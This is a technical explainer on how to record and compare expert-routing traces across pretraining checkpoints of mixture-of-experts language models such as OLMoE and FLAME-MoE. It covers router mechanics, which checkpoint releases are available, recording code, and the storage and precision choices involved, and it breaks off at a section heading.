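# Recording and comparing expert routing across the pretraining checkpoints of mixture-of-experts language models

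## What is a routing trace, and why compare traces across checkpoints?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In an ordinary or "dense" model, all tokens go through the same feed-forward network within a layer, so every token uses all of the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

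A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small learned component, the router, sends each token through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token, and several large models use the design, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4.

A routing trace is a record of which experts each token in a text is sent to. The router learns this division of labour during training, without being told, for example, that expert 12 should handle verbs, and the division can change as training continues. Developers usually save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. If they publish these, anyone can run the same text through each checkpoint and record a trace for each one.

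### Inside one layer

OLMoE-1B-7B is a good example to keep in mind. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) released it in *OLMoE*, together with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The model has 16 layers with 64 experts in each, and every token goes to 8 experts per layer. Each token uses 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the unused parameters are in the other 56 experts in each layer.

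When a token's vector *x* arrives at a layer, the router multiplies it by a learned matrix and gets 64 scores, one per expert. These are the router logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into 64 positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer keeps the 8 highest and ignores the others, which is top-k routing with k = 8. Each of the 8 experts then processes *x*, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's softmax value, its routing weight, and adds up the results:

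$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the list of router logits and *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*.

Suppose there are four experts and k = 2, with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Softmax gives roughly 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The layer's output is 0.61 times the first expert's output plus 0.22 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. The two weights add up to 0.83. Some models rescale the chosen weights to sum to 1, but the OLMoE configuration in Hugging Face's widely used model library leaves that option off by default.

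The router is tiny. OLMoE's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so each router is a matrix of 2,048 × 64 = 131,072 parameters, and all sixteen routers together come to about 2 million, or 0.03% of the model. (The vector that the router scores is another matter, since everything in the earlier layers has had a hand in it.)

For each token at each layer, OLMoE chooses 8 of 64 experts, so there are C(64,8) = 4,426,165,368 possible choices. Mixtral, a well-known earlier model that activates 2 of 8 experts, has 28. If two OLMoE checkpoints send a token to exactly the same eight experts at a layer, chance is a poor explanation. Sharing only one or two of the eight could easily happen by chance.

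In some models, every token goes through one or more shared experts, whatever its scores. The seven models in *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) also have 64 experts with 8 active per token, but 2 of the 8 are shared, so the router chooses only six. Shared experts are meant to learn what all text has in common, leaving the others free to specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues found slightly worse performance when they replaced one of four routed experts per token with a shared one. This cut the number of possible expert sets from 35,960 to 4,495, which they suspect outweighed the benefit. OLMoE therefore has no shared experts, and all eight places in its trace can change. Anyone comparing checkpoints of a model like FLAME-MoE has to know whether the trace includes the shared experts, because they match every time and give no information about the router.

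### Two penalties that act on routing

Training mostly consists of reducing the model's prediction error. Mixture-of-experts developers commonly add two penalties that bear directly on the router.

The load-balancing loss penalises the model when a few experts get most of the tokens. For each expert, take the fraction of the batch's tokens that went to it, *f*ᵢ, and the routing probability that it received over the batch, *P*ᵢ. Multiply the two, sum over all the experts, and scale by the number of experts:

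$$\mathcal{L}_{LB} = N_E \sum_{i=1}^{N_E} f_i \, P_i$$

The fraction *f*ᵢ is a count, so training cannot adjust it smoothly. The penalty therefore acts on *P*ᵢ, most strongly for the experts that already have the most tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version without this penalty, every token in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, but the others remained nearly idle while still taking up memory.

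The router z-loss penalises large router logits, which can cause numerical problems and unstable training. Adding the same number to all 64 logits changes the z-loss but not the softmax values or the top 8 experts. Raw logits can therefore drift from one checkpoint to the next while every token still goes to the same experts, so a comparison of routing has to start from the chosen experts.

OLMoE and FLAME-MoE both add the load-balancing loss to the prediction error with a weight of 0.01 and the z-loss with a weight of 0.001. Neither penalty determines which token belongs with which expert. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that load balancing depends only on aggregate routing statistics, and that the prediction error scores only the route the token actually took. A vast number of assignments would satisfy the balancing penalty equally well, so researchers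 have to measure which one a model ends up with and how early.

### The trace as a table

A routing trace is a table with four indices: checkpoint, token position, layer and rank. Each entry is the number of an expert. Rank 1 is the expert with the highest routing weight for that token, rank 2 the next, and so on down to rank k. OLMoE has 16 layers and 8 ranks, which makes 128 entries per token per checkpoint, so a text of a thousand tokens run through five checkpoints yields 640,000 entries. A trace may also include the routing weights, but it does not record what the experts computed.

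The index is the token's position in the text, not the word itself. If "bank" occurs twice, each occurrence gets its own set of entries, because the different surrounding words change the vector that reaches the router.

Here is an invented trace for a probe text of three tokens, "The cat slept". The model has two layers with six experts each, numbered 0 to 5, and k = 2. Each cell lists the rank 1 expert first.

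| Layer | Token | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 1 | cat | 2, 5 | 0, 3 |
| 1 | slept | 0, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | The | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | cat | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 2 | slept | 2, 4 | 2, 5 |

In layer 1, "The" keeps both its experts, while "cat" and "slept" swap theirs with each other, so only two of the six assignments survive. In layer 2, "The" and "cat" both keep their two experts, though the order flips for "The", so expert 0 now has the larger weight in its output. "Slept" keeps expert 2 but switches from expert 4 to expert 5, so five of the six assignments survive.

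In the same six rows, layer 1's routing changes more than layer 2's, but the number of tokens each expert receives gives the opposite impression. In layer 1, every expert receives exactly one token at both checkpoints, so the counts are balanced and unchanged even though the routing is different. In layer 2, expert 4's count drops to zero and expert 5's rises to two, even though the routing changes less.

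Comparing expert numbers between the two columns makes sense only because both checkpoints come from one training run. Expert 2 at the late checkpoint is the same block of parameters as expert 2 at the early checkpoint, after more training. Expert numbering is arbitrary between models that started from different random values, so a match between them would mean nothing.

### Counts from training, traces from fixed text

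Developers routinely collect counts of this kind while a model trains. The quantity is usually called expert load, the share of a layer's token assignments that go to one expert. Ai2, the institute that led the work on OLMoE, publishes a training library, OLMo-core, whose code reduces the finer detail to counts. In *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router*, the router produces the expert numbers for every token in the batch, and the code tallies them into one count per expert and adds the counts to a running total. It then logs "load imbalance", the busiest expert's count divided by the average count, and by default resets the total to zero. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.moe.config* describes a similar logging option, with a detailed mode that adds per-layer breakdowns and a setting for how many of the most and least used experts to report.

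Those logs omit most of the routing data. One OLMoE training batch holds 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, which produce about 33.6 million expert choices in each layer. A tally per expert reduces these choices to 64 numbers per layer, and the imbalance ratio reduces them to one. These summaries are enough to detect a router that has collapsed onto a few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues plotted such counts to show the idle experts in the run without a balancing penalty.

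But the tally cannot show whether a token changed experts, as layer 1 of the toy trace illustrates. The text also differs at every training step, so if an expert's load goes up, the router may have changed, or the batch may have contained more of the kind of text that already went to that expert. In the finished OLMoE, for example, nearly all tokens from arXiv, the repository of scientific papers, have one particular first-layer expert among their eight. A batch with more physics papers would raise that expert's load even if the model had not changed. OLMoE's developers shuffled the training data, and with millions of tokens per batch the mixture should stay fairly even, so a slow drift in load over thousands of steps probably does reflect a change in the model, though it would not show which tokens moved.

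Saving every token's expert numbers during training would take extra resources and would not help much in comparing checkpoints, because each batch contains different passages. OLMoE's training made 1.3 passes through its data, so most passages came up once and the rest twice, which leaves almost nothing to compare a token's routing with.

Running a fixed probe text through saved checkpoints deals with both difficulties. Because the text stays the same, differences between traces come from the parameters, apart from small numerical effects, and we can compare each token position across checkpoints. Muennighoff and colleagues did this for OLMoE with a random 0.5% of the validation set of C4, a collection of web pages, comparing four earlier checkpoints with the last one. Kang and colleagues ran their own validation text through the checkpoints of FLAME-MoE.

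OLMoE's published checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, or about 20 billion tokens of training, so a trace will not show that a token moved to another expert and came back between two checkpoints. Training logs can cover every step, so their load counts are still useful for studying what happens between checkpoints, though they cannot replace a trace. The probe text is also a sample, and routing on web pages may differ from routing on program code.

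### What a comparison can settle

One reason to compare traces across checkpoints is to find out when expert assignments settle. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one, token by token, shows how early the expert sets start to agree. Router saturation, the most common measure, is an average of that agreement. The timing also matters for fine-tuning. After pretraining, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to follow instructions and found that it did better without the load-balancing loss. Even without that loss, load imbalance on the fine-tuning data went down very slightly, probably, they suggest, because pretraining fixes most expert assignments early. The evidence for that explanation comes from comparing traces, and load counts could not have provided it.

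A trace also records the layer, so it can show whether routing settles earlier in some layers than in others. Model designers already treat layers differently. FLAME-MoE has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer and experts only from the second onward. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model, has the same design because load balancing converged more slowly in the first layer. Traces could show whether individual tokens also keep changing experts for longer in that layer.

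Comparing traces across checkpoints can also show how a particular expert developed. Researchers who want to know what experts do mostly study finished models. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. In layer 7 of the finished OLMoE, expert 37 is the top-ranked expert for every occurrence of "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Christmas" in the C4 sample. Tracing the same sentences at earlier checkpoints can show whether these words already went to expert 37 when training was 1% done or switched to it from another expert halfway through, which can't be determined from the final model alone. Kang and colleagues ran a similar test on FLAME-MoE. They picked the two tokens most closely tied to each expert at the end of training and checked how often those tokens had gone to the same expert earlier in training.

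An expert has "the same role" here if it receives the same tokens, though what it does with them may change. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the neurons inside experts keep reorganising during pretraining while the ranking of the experts stays fairly stable.

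## Which open models release the checkpoints this needs?

Very few mixture-of-experts models come with the checkpoints this comparison needs. When Muennighoff and colleagues released OLMoE in September 2024, they counted the public checkpoints of fourteen mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE had 244 and OpenMoE, an earlier open model, had 6. The other twelve, including Mixtral, DeepSeek-V2 and Grok, had one each.

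A single checkpoint yields only one routing trace, so there is nothing to compare. Some developers also publish a chat version of their model, but comparing the two versions would show how fine-tuning changed the routing, not how pretraining did. Two generations of a model family can't replace two checkpoints unless the newer model continues the older one's training, because expert numbers don't correspond between separate training runs. Retraining the model to get the missing checkpoints usually isn't possible, since most of these developers disclose little or nothing about their training data.

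### What a study needs

The checkpoints have to come from one training run and share a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If the tokenizer changed, the fiftieth token at one checkpoint could be a different piece of text from the fiftieth token at the next. Even within OLMoE's releases, Zhou and colleagues ran into a vocabulary mismatch with some later checkpoints and had to load the tokenizer from the finished model instead.

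With public training data, a researcher can choose probe text the model has not trained on and check whether the data mixture changed during training. Training logs also help because they cover the steps between checkpoints.

The table lists the main releases. "Chosen by router" leaves out any network that every token goes through automatically.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen by router | Always active | Training tokens | Pretraining checkpoints | Spacing | Routing traces |
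|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B-0924 | 64 | 8 | None | 5.1 trillion | 244 | 5,000 steps (21 billion tokens) | None listed |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-0125, second stage | 64 | 8 | None | 100 billion | 5 | About 5,000 steps | None listed |
| FLAME-MoE (seven models) | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | 4.4 to 23.1 billion | 10 per model | 0.4 to 2.3 billion tokens | Listed as released |
| OpenMoE-8B/32E | 32 | 2 | 1 feed-forward network | 1.1 trillion | 7 | 90 to 200 billion tokens | None listed |
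| Instella-MoE | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | – | 3 | Ends of training stages | – |

### The two versions of OLMoE

OLMoE-1B-7B-0924, the September 2024 version, has by far the longest series of checkpoints. Each has its own branch in the model's Hugging Face repository. According to the model card, Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924*, passing the branch name "step10000-tokens41B" to the loading function retrieves the checkpoint from step 10,000. A few lines of code list all the branches.

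At two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint takes up about 14 gigabytes and the whole series about 3.4 terabytes, so it makes sense to pick a subset. Zhou and colleagues used 34 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 1,200,000, an average of about 36,000 steps, or 150 billion tokens, apart.

The end of the OLMoE series is easy to misread because training split into two runs at step 1,200,000. In one, the developers annealed the checkpoint from that step, training it on a final 100 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) to zero. This brought the total to about 1.22 million steps. The main branch holds the annealed model, according to the card for a fine-tuned version, Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924-SFT*. The original run also continued a little past step 1,200,000. A copy of the model card, FriendliAI's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924*, mentions a few later checkpoints that the developers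 did not use.

The correct checkpoint order goes straight from step 1,200,000 to the finished model on the main branch. Those later checkpoints are not ancestors of the finished model, so sorting the branches by step number and putting the finished model last would wrongly include them in its history.

The January 2025 version, OLMoE-1B-7B-0125, allows a closer look at annealing, the second stage of training. Zhou and colleagues used five checkpoints from this stage, from step 5,000 to step 23,842, with steps counted separately from the first stage. At OLMoE's batch size, 23,842 steps is 100 billion tokens, the length of the annealing phase.

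The two versions differ in what changed during annealing. For the first, Muennighoff and colleagues reshuffled the existing data, so the main change was the falling learning rate. For the second, they also changed the data mixture, cutting filtered web pages from about 95% of the data to about half and making mathematics 17.5%. If tokens switch experts over those five checkpoints, the cause could be the learning rate or the data.

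The two versions used the same data mixture for the first stage, but they may still be different runs, so their expert numbers may not match. A routing trace would help settle this. If the first checkpoint of the second stage sends tokens to the same expert numbers as the 0924 model at step 1,200,000 far more often than expected by chance, the two almost certainly share an ancestor.

It also helps to list the branches before planning a study around them. The model card for the newer version, Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0125*, repeats the loading example with "step10000-tokens41B", but soon after the release a user told Ai2 on the repository's discussion page that the branch for step 1,200,000 was missing.

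### FLAME-MoE as a research platform

FLAME-MoE's checkpoints cover a much shorter stretch of training and are closer together. Kang and colleagues built FLAME-MoE for research into how mixture-of-experts models train, following the example of Pythia. Pythia is a suite of dense models with public checkpoints that many researchers have used to study memorisation and other effects of training.

All seven FLAME-MoE models have the same routing setup, but their active parameters range from 38 million to 1.7 billion, so researchers can use them to study whether routing develops differently in larger models. To choose the model sizes, Kang and colleagues trained 16 models of different sizes at each of four computing budgets, then fitted curves to the results to find the best balance of parameters and training tokens for a given budget. The best balance had more of both at larger budgets, so the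 smallest model trained on 4.4 billion tokens and the largest on 23.1 billion. If their routing differs, the cause could be size or length of training.

Each model has ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Based on the batch size that Kang and colleagues give, they are about 210 steps apart for the smallest model and 1,100 for the largest. The learning rate is constant for most of training and falls only in the last tenth, between the ninth and tenth checkpoints. The final checkpoint, which would normally be the reference, is therefore the only one saved after the learning rate falls.

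FLAME-MoE is also unusual in offering ready-made routing traces. The CMU-FLAME model card lists them among the materials in the project's GitHub repository, along with the training scripts and logs. Researchers can use these traces without loading every checkpoint, but the traces only cover text the developers chose, so studying routing on any other text requires running the checkpoints.

### OpenMoE and Instella

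OpenMoE is older, and its checkpoints are much further apart. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes several models, but only OpenMoE-8B/32E has intermediate checkpoints. Every sixth layer of that model has experts, which leaves four layers to trace. In those layers, an ordinary feed-forward network also processes every token, much as a shared expert would.

Xue and colleagues announced five intermediate checkpoints, 200 billion tokens apart. Zhou and colleagues worked with seven, labelled 200, 400, 600, 800 and 890 billion, 1 trillion and 1.1 trillion tokens.

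The training recipe changed between the checkpoints at 600 and 800 billion tokens. For the first 780 billion tokens, more than half of the data was code, and the model was trained to fill in missing stretches of text as well as continue passages. Xue and colleagues saw progress slow down, so they cut code to 15% of the data and switched to ordinary next-token prediction. The second checkpoint comes only 20 billion tokens after the switch. Any change in routing between the two checkpoints mixes the effects of the old and new recipes, and there is no checkpoint in between to separate them.

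Instella-MoE, released in 2026, is even less useful for this purpose. Zhou and colleagues used six checkpoints (Pretrain, Midtrain, Base, SFT, DPO and Think). The last three come from fine-tuning after pretraining. The first three mostly mark the ends of training stages, so the checkpoints don't show routing changes within the main stage, where one would expect most of them. Zhou and colleagues used Instella mainly to study what happens after pretraining, which it suits better.

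### What the spacing hides

OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at step 5,000, after about 21 billion tokens. That is 0.4% of OLMoE's training tokens, but nearly as many as were used to train the largest FLAME-MoE model, whose ninth checkpoint is at almost the same token count.

OLMoE's first checkpoint is at step 5,000. Its learning rate peaked by step 2,500, so the router had already trained through the whole warm-up and another 2,500 steps at close to the peak rate. If a token has the same eight experts at step 5,000 as in the finished model, we can't tell from the published checkpoints whether it acquired them at step 200 or step 4,900. OpenMoE leaves a longer gap, with its first checkpoint after about 100,000 steps, going by the step counts in Xue and colleagues.

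The largest FLAME-MoE model has eight checkpoints before 20 billion tokens. These give some idea of what early routing looks like, but they are an imperfect substitute for the early checkpoints missing from OLMoE, because the two models differ in more than size. FLAME-MoE has shared experts and a dense first layer. Its batches are also half as large, so by 21 billion tokens its router has had about 10,000 updates, compared with about 5,000 for OLMoE's.

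How early a checkpoint is depends on whether training is measured in tokens or as a share of the full run. The first checkpoint of the largest FLAME-MoE model comes after about one-ninth as many tokens as OLMoE's, but it is 10% of the way through training, compared with 0.4% for OLMoE. A finding that routing has settled "by the first checkpoint" would therefore mean quite different things for the two models.

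Measures that compare neighbouring checkpoints have a similar problem. Neighbours are 0.44 billion tokens apart in the smallest FLAME-MoE model and up to 200 billion apart in OpenMoE, so a larger change between neighbours in OpenMoE might only reflect the extra training between them.

One way to see the missing phase is to rerun the start of training and save checkpoints more often. Ai2 has done this for a dense model, releasing the extra checkpoints as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. Doing the same for OLMoE should take fairly little compute. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 256 H100 GPUs for about ten days, so the first 5,000 steps should take the same machines about an hour, or roughly 250 GPU-hours. The code and data are public. However, small numerical differences can build up over thousands of steps, so the experts in the new run might not line up with the published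 ones. Comparing the new run's trace at step 5,000 with the published checkpoint's would show how closely they match.

### Training a small model instead

Researchers can also train their own models instead of using published checkpoints. *LibMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for this. It trains language models with 0.15 or 0.68 billion parameters from scratch, on as few as 6 billion tokens. The paper's mixture-of-experts training runs took 6 to 44 hours on four H100 GPUs.

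LibMoE has built-in tools for monitoring routing decisions and expert use during training. It also includes seven routing methods and keeps the rest of the model fixed when switching between them, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between two runs to the method. Training a model with FLAME-MoE's public scripts is another option, since its smallest model took only 5.7 H100-hours to train and its largest 560.5.

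Someone who controls the training run can record a routing trace at any step they choose, such as step 0, when the router is still random, and every fifty steps after that. They can run the probe text during training and save only the trace, which takes far less space than saving the whole model. They can also train the same model several times from different random starting values. The releases in the table are built around one run of each model, so we can't tell from them whether routing would have settled at the same pace in another run.

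LibMoE also supports sparse upcycling, in which the experts start as copies of an already trained network. Nguyen and colleagues upcycle a model that handles images and text, but they add experts only to the image encoder and the component that connects it to the language model. This is less useful here because the language model itself stays dense and has no expert routing of text to trace.

The main drawback of small runs is that they are short. Six billion tokens is less than a third of what OLMoE was trained on before its first public checkpoint, and about a thousandth of its full training. Nguyen and colleagues themselves argue that the real strengths of mixture-of-experts models emerge only in large-scale training. A small run can show how an initially random router begins to divide up the tokens, but we need a series of checkpoints like OLMoE's to find out whether that division lasts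 through trillions more tokens.

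## How is a routing trace recorded?

Recording a routing trace means running the probe text through a checkpoint once and saving which experts each router chooses. The model doesn't train on the text or generate any. The code for OLMoE is short because Hugging Face's model library can return the router's scores. Most of the effort is in keeping everything except the checkpoint the same between traces.

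In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
# Once, before loading any model
for each document in the probe text:
    token_ids = tokenize(document), cut to the first 2,048 tokens
    save the document number, positions and token_ids

# Once per checkpoint
for revision in ["step10000-tokens41B", ..., "main"]:
    model = load("allenai/OLMoE-1B-7B-0924", revision, precision = bfloat16)
    switch the model to evaluation mode
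    for each saved document:
        output = model(token_ids, output_router_logits = True, use_cache = False)
        for layer in 0 to 15:
            scores  = output.router_logits[layer]     # 64 scores per token
            experts = numbers of the 8 highest scores, highest first
            save experts as one-byte integers
```

Tokenizing happens before the loop over checkpoints, so every checkpoint gets the same token IDs. Evaluation mode turns off any randomness used only in training, such as the noise that OLMo-core's router can optionally add to its input. If the noise stayed on, two traces of the same checkpoint would differ.

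The model processes all the tokens of a document together in a single forward pass, and each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the checkpoints generated text instead, each would produce something different. Position 300 would then hold a different token in each trace, so the traces couldn't be compared token by token.

The same pass also produces next-token predictions, which are a useful check because their average error on the probe text should mostly fall as training continues. If the error jumps at one checkpoint, the cause is more likely to be the wrong tokenizer or a damaged download than a real change in the model. The predictions use a lot of memory, with 50,304 scores per token (one for each vocabulary entry) compared with 16 × 64 = 1,024 router scores, so it's best to reduce them to one error value per token straight away.

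A token's document number, position and token ID are the same at every checkpoint, so all the traces can share one list of them. Each value fits in two bytes for a text of this size, so the list takes 6 MB for a million tokens. Without it, a researcher could see that the token in row 48,113 changed experts between checkpoints, but not that the token was "Tuesday".

### Choosing the probe text

The probe text limits what a trace can show. The web pages that Muennighoff and colleagues used, for example, reveal little about the routing of Chinese text or program code.

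Zhou and colleagues used more varied text, made up of eleven groups of documents covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine, Chinese, finance and law. Several subjects have separate groups for ordinary text and multiple-choice questions. Each group has 128 documents, each cut to at most 2,048 tokens, with no chat formatting or other special tokens added. The full set has at most 2.9 million tokens.

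They also split each group in half, using 64 documents to look for patterns and the other 64 to check them. This is sensible because OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its layers, and across dozens of checkpoints a few experts will seem to gain or lose a particular kind of text just because of which documents were sampled.

The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens. Words in one document tend to share a topic, so a million tokens from 2,000 short documents are usually a better sample than a million from 250 long ones. This is another reason to save each token's document number. To estimate the uncertainty in one routing measure, Zhou and colleagues redrew whole documents at random 200 times and recalculated the measure each time. Redrawing single tokens would have treated neighbouring words as independent and made the result look more certain than it was.

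A million tokens is plenty for studying whole experts, since each expert in an OLMoE layer receives an eighth of them on average, or 125,000. It may be far too few for studying particular words, because a word that appears once in every 100,000 tokens would come up only ten times. Researchers who want to follow a word such as "Tuesday" through training should add documents that contain it before recording the first trace, since adding text later means loading all the checkpoints again.

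### What the software returns

In Hugging Face's library, the option `output_router_logits` makes the model return one array of router logits per layer. According to the library's documentation for OLMoE, each array has the shape (batch, sequence length, number of experts). OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so a single document of 2,048 tokens gives 16 arrays of 1 × 2,048 × 64 numbers.

The documentation describes these numbers as "Raw router logits (post-softmax)", which is a contradiction, since softmax turns raw logits into probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the top 8 experts are the same either way, but anyone who saves the scores needs to know which kind they have. They can check by adding up the 64 numbers for one token, because probabilities sum to 1 and logits almost never do. Any negative number also shows that the scores are logits.

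Mistaking probabilities for logits would distort the routing weights. In the earlier four-expert example, applying softmax again to the probabilities 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03 would turn them into roughly 0.35, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, which would make the routing look much more even than it is. If the library does return probabilities, a researcher can still recover the difference between two logits by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

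When documents of different lengths go through the model in one batch, the software fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. The arrays have a row for every position, and the documentation doesn't mention removing the padding rows. If a 100-token document shares a batch with a 2,048-token one, 95% of the shorter document's rows could be padding. The tokenizer supplies an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks the real tokens, and the recording code should keep only the rows for those tokens. Zhou and colleagues left padding out of their statistics. Running one document at a time avoids the problem but takes longer.

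OLMo-core's router has more clearly defined outputs. According to its documentation, the normal output includes the chosen experts' weights and indices, both with the shape (batch, sequence length, k), and a separate function returns the unnormalised logits. But Ai2 didn't train OLMoE with this router. Its training instructions use a branch of an older library, so the published checkpoints would probably need converting first.

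vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, combines the batch and sequence dimensions, so its OLMoE router scores have the shape (tokens, experts). It can also record expert numbers directly. As vLLM's *routed experts replay* explains, the program saves them in an array of layers × tokens × k, just after the step that selects the experts. This is already a routing trace, but without the scores. The numbers start out as 32-bit integers, and vLLM's *routed experts capturer* describes how the program later converts them to a smaller type.

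Hugging Face's *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* adds a guide to doing something similar in Hugging Face's own library. The developers first built the feature into the model code, then removed it and documented how users could add it themselves. They intended it for reinforcement learning in which vLLM generates text and Hugging Face's library trains the model on it. Replay makes a model use recorded expert choices instead of making new ones, and it could also be useful in experiments on checkpoints.

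FLAME-MoE needs a different approach because Kang and colleagues trained it with Megatron-LM, a library for large-scale training. Researchers don't need to record routing for text that the ready-made traces cover. For new text, they can attach a hook to each router. A hook is a function that runs whenever the part of the model it is attached to produces output.

### How much to store

An OLMoE expert number is between 0 and 63, so it fits in one byte. Recording the 8 experts chosen for each token in each of the 16 layers takes 128 MB per checkpoint for one million tokens. Keeping all 64 logits instead, at two bytes each, takes about 2 GB. For all 244 checkpoints, the expert numbers take 31 GB and the logits take 500 GB.

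| Saved for each token at each layer | Bytes | One checkpoint | 244 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 expert numbers | 8 | 128 MB | 31 GB |
| 8 expert numbers and their routing weights | 24 | 384 MB | 94 GB |
| The same, plus the ninth expert's number and the selection margin | 27 | 432 MB | 105 GB |
| All 64 logits | 128 | 2.0 GB | 500 GB |

If a trace records only the expert numbers, we can tell that a token switched from expert 4 to expert 5, but not whether the decision was close. Expert 5 may have narrowly missed selection in ninth place before a slight change in score moved it up to eighth. Or it may have been fiftieth, which would mean the router's scores changed much more. The selection margin, the gap in score between the last expert chosen and the first one left out, helps tell these cases apart. It also shows which choices rounding could flip.

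Expert numbers alone also don't show changes in the routing weights. If a token keeps the same eight experts in the same order but the weight of the first rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the trace would look unchanged, although the layer's output could be quite different. It's simpler to save the weights themselves than the eight chosen logits. In OLMoE, each softmax value depends on all 64 logits, so those eight wouldn't be enough to recover the weights.

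Weights are not always comparable between models, either. The router that Nguyen and colleagues describe in LibMoE picks the top k experts first, then applies softmax (or another function) only to their logits. With the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and k = 2, it would choose the same two experts as OLMoE's formula but weight them about 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.61 and 0.22.

The third option in the table seems like the best default. It takes about a fifth as much storage as saving all the logits and is enough for most questions about close decisions. The full logits are needed to follow an expert that is well outside the top 8, or to measure how evenly the router spreads its probability over all 64. The expert numbers are worth saving even with the full logits, because rounding can make two experts with originally different scores tied in the file. For example, the common two-byte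 format bfloat16 can only represent logits between 4 and 8 in steps of 1/32. For the same reason, the margin should come from the scores before rounding.

If the smallest record turns out to be too little, anyone can run the checkpoints again, because they are public. Processing a million tokens with OLMoE takes about 2.6 quadrillion arithmetic operations, which a modern data-centre GPU can do in a few minutes at most. Downloading each 14 GB checkpoint will probably take longer. Storage is hardly a constraint for FLAME-MoE, whose largest model has 17 layers with routers and ten checkpoints. The full logits for a million tokens at all ten checkpoints take up only about 22 GB.

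### What has to stay the same

Changing the tokenizer is the most damaging mistake. Each token's number is a row number in the model's table of starting vectors. If a tokenizer with a different vocabulary gives "cat" another number, the checkpoint looks up the vector for some other word, and the routers process that word's vector instead. The trace would then show a large change in routing that training didn't cause.

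The vocabulary mismatch in OLMoE's five second-stage 0125 checkpoints could easily have given them different token sequences from the other OLMoE checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by loading the published 0125 base model's tokenizer for those five, which gave every OLMoE checkpoint identical token sequences without changing any parameters. OpenMoE and Instella received the same raw text but split it with their own tokenizers, so their traces can be compared with OLMoE's document by document but not token by token.

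**Context length** can affect routing because a token's vector depends on the text before it. If one run uses windows of 4,096 tokens and another uses 2,048, the 2,049th token of a long document has 2,048 tokens of context in the first run and none in the second, so it may go to different experts even if both runs use the same checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues cut every document off at 2,048 tokens, which is simple but leaves out routing past that point.

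**Document packing** means putting several short documents into one window. Developers usually do this in training, with an end-of-text token between documents, to avoid wasting computation on padding. In a probe text, packing can let one document affect the routing of the next. If a study packs documents, they need to be in the same order for every checkpoint. Giving each document its own window is safer and takes little extra computation for a million tokens.

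Numerical precision affects close decisions, since a small rounding difference can swap the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts. Zhou and colleagues ran most models in bfloat16, and they converted the parameters of one Instella checkpoint from a 32-bit format to match. Some software can calculate the router's scores at higher precision than the rest of the model. In its documentation, the cloud computing company Together AI recommends this for numerical stability and for closer agreement with a separate program that runs the finished model. The higher precision removes rounding in the router, but not the rounding from earlier layers that has already affected the token's vector.

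In OLMoE, the documents in a batch don't compete for experts, because each token's eight experts process it however many other tokens they have. But a GPU may add up numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the slightly different rounding can change which experts are chosen. Keeping the batches, the software version and the type of GPU the same removes most of this variation. Recording one checkpoint twice with different batch sizes gives a quick estimate of how often the chosen experts change.

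### Recording other kinds of router

The procedure above assumes that the router picks k experts for each token, that these are the k experts with the highest scores, and that they always process the token. Many models violate at least one of these assumptions, so what is recorded has to change for those models.

Shared experts are the easiest to handle, since the recording code can leave them out or store them separately. Sometimes the code doesn't implement them as separate experts. For example, Instella's configuration lists two shared experts, but the software implements them as one network of twice the width. Zhou and colleagues analysed this network separately from the other experts.

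It is also somewhat unclear how many experts the FLAME-MoE router chooses from. If the total of 64 that Kang and colleagues give includes the two shared experts, the router chooses six from 62 rather than 64. Counting the scores it produces per token would settle this, and is worth doing because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of experts.

When a model has ordinary layers as well as expert layers, saving the model's own layer numbers prevents someone from later mistaking the second expert layer for the model's second layer. For example, OpenMoE's four expert layers are numbers 5, 11, 17 and 23 when counting from zero, while Instella's run from 1 to 26.

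#### Experts with limited capacity

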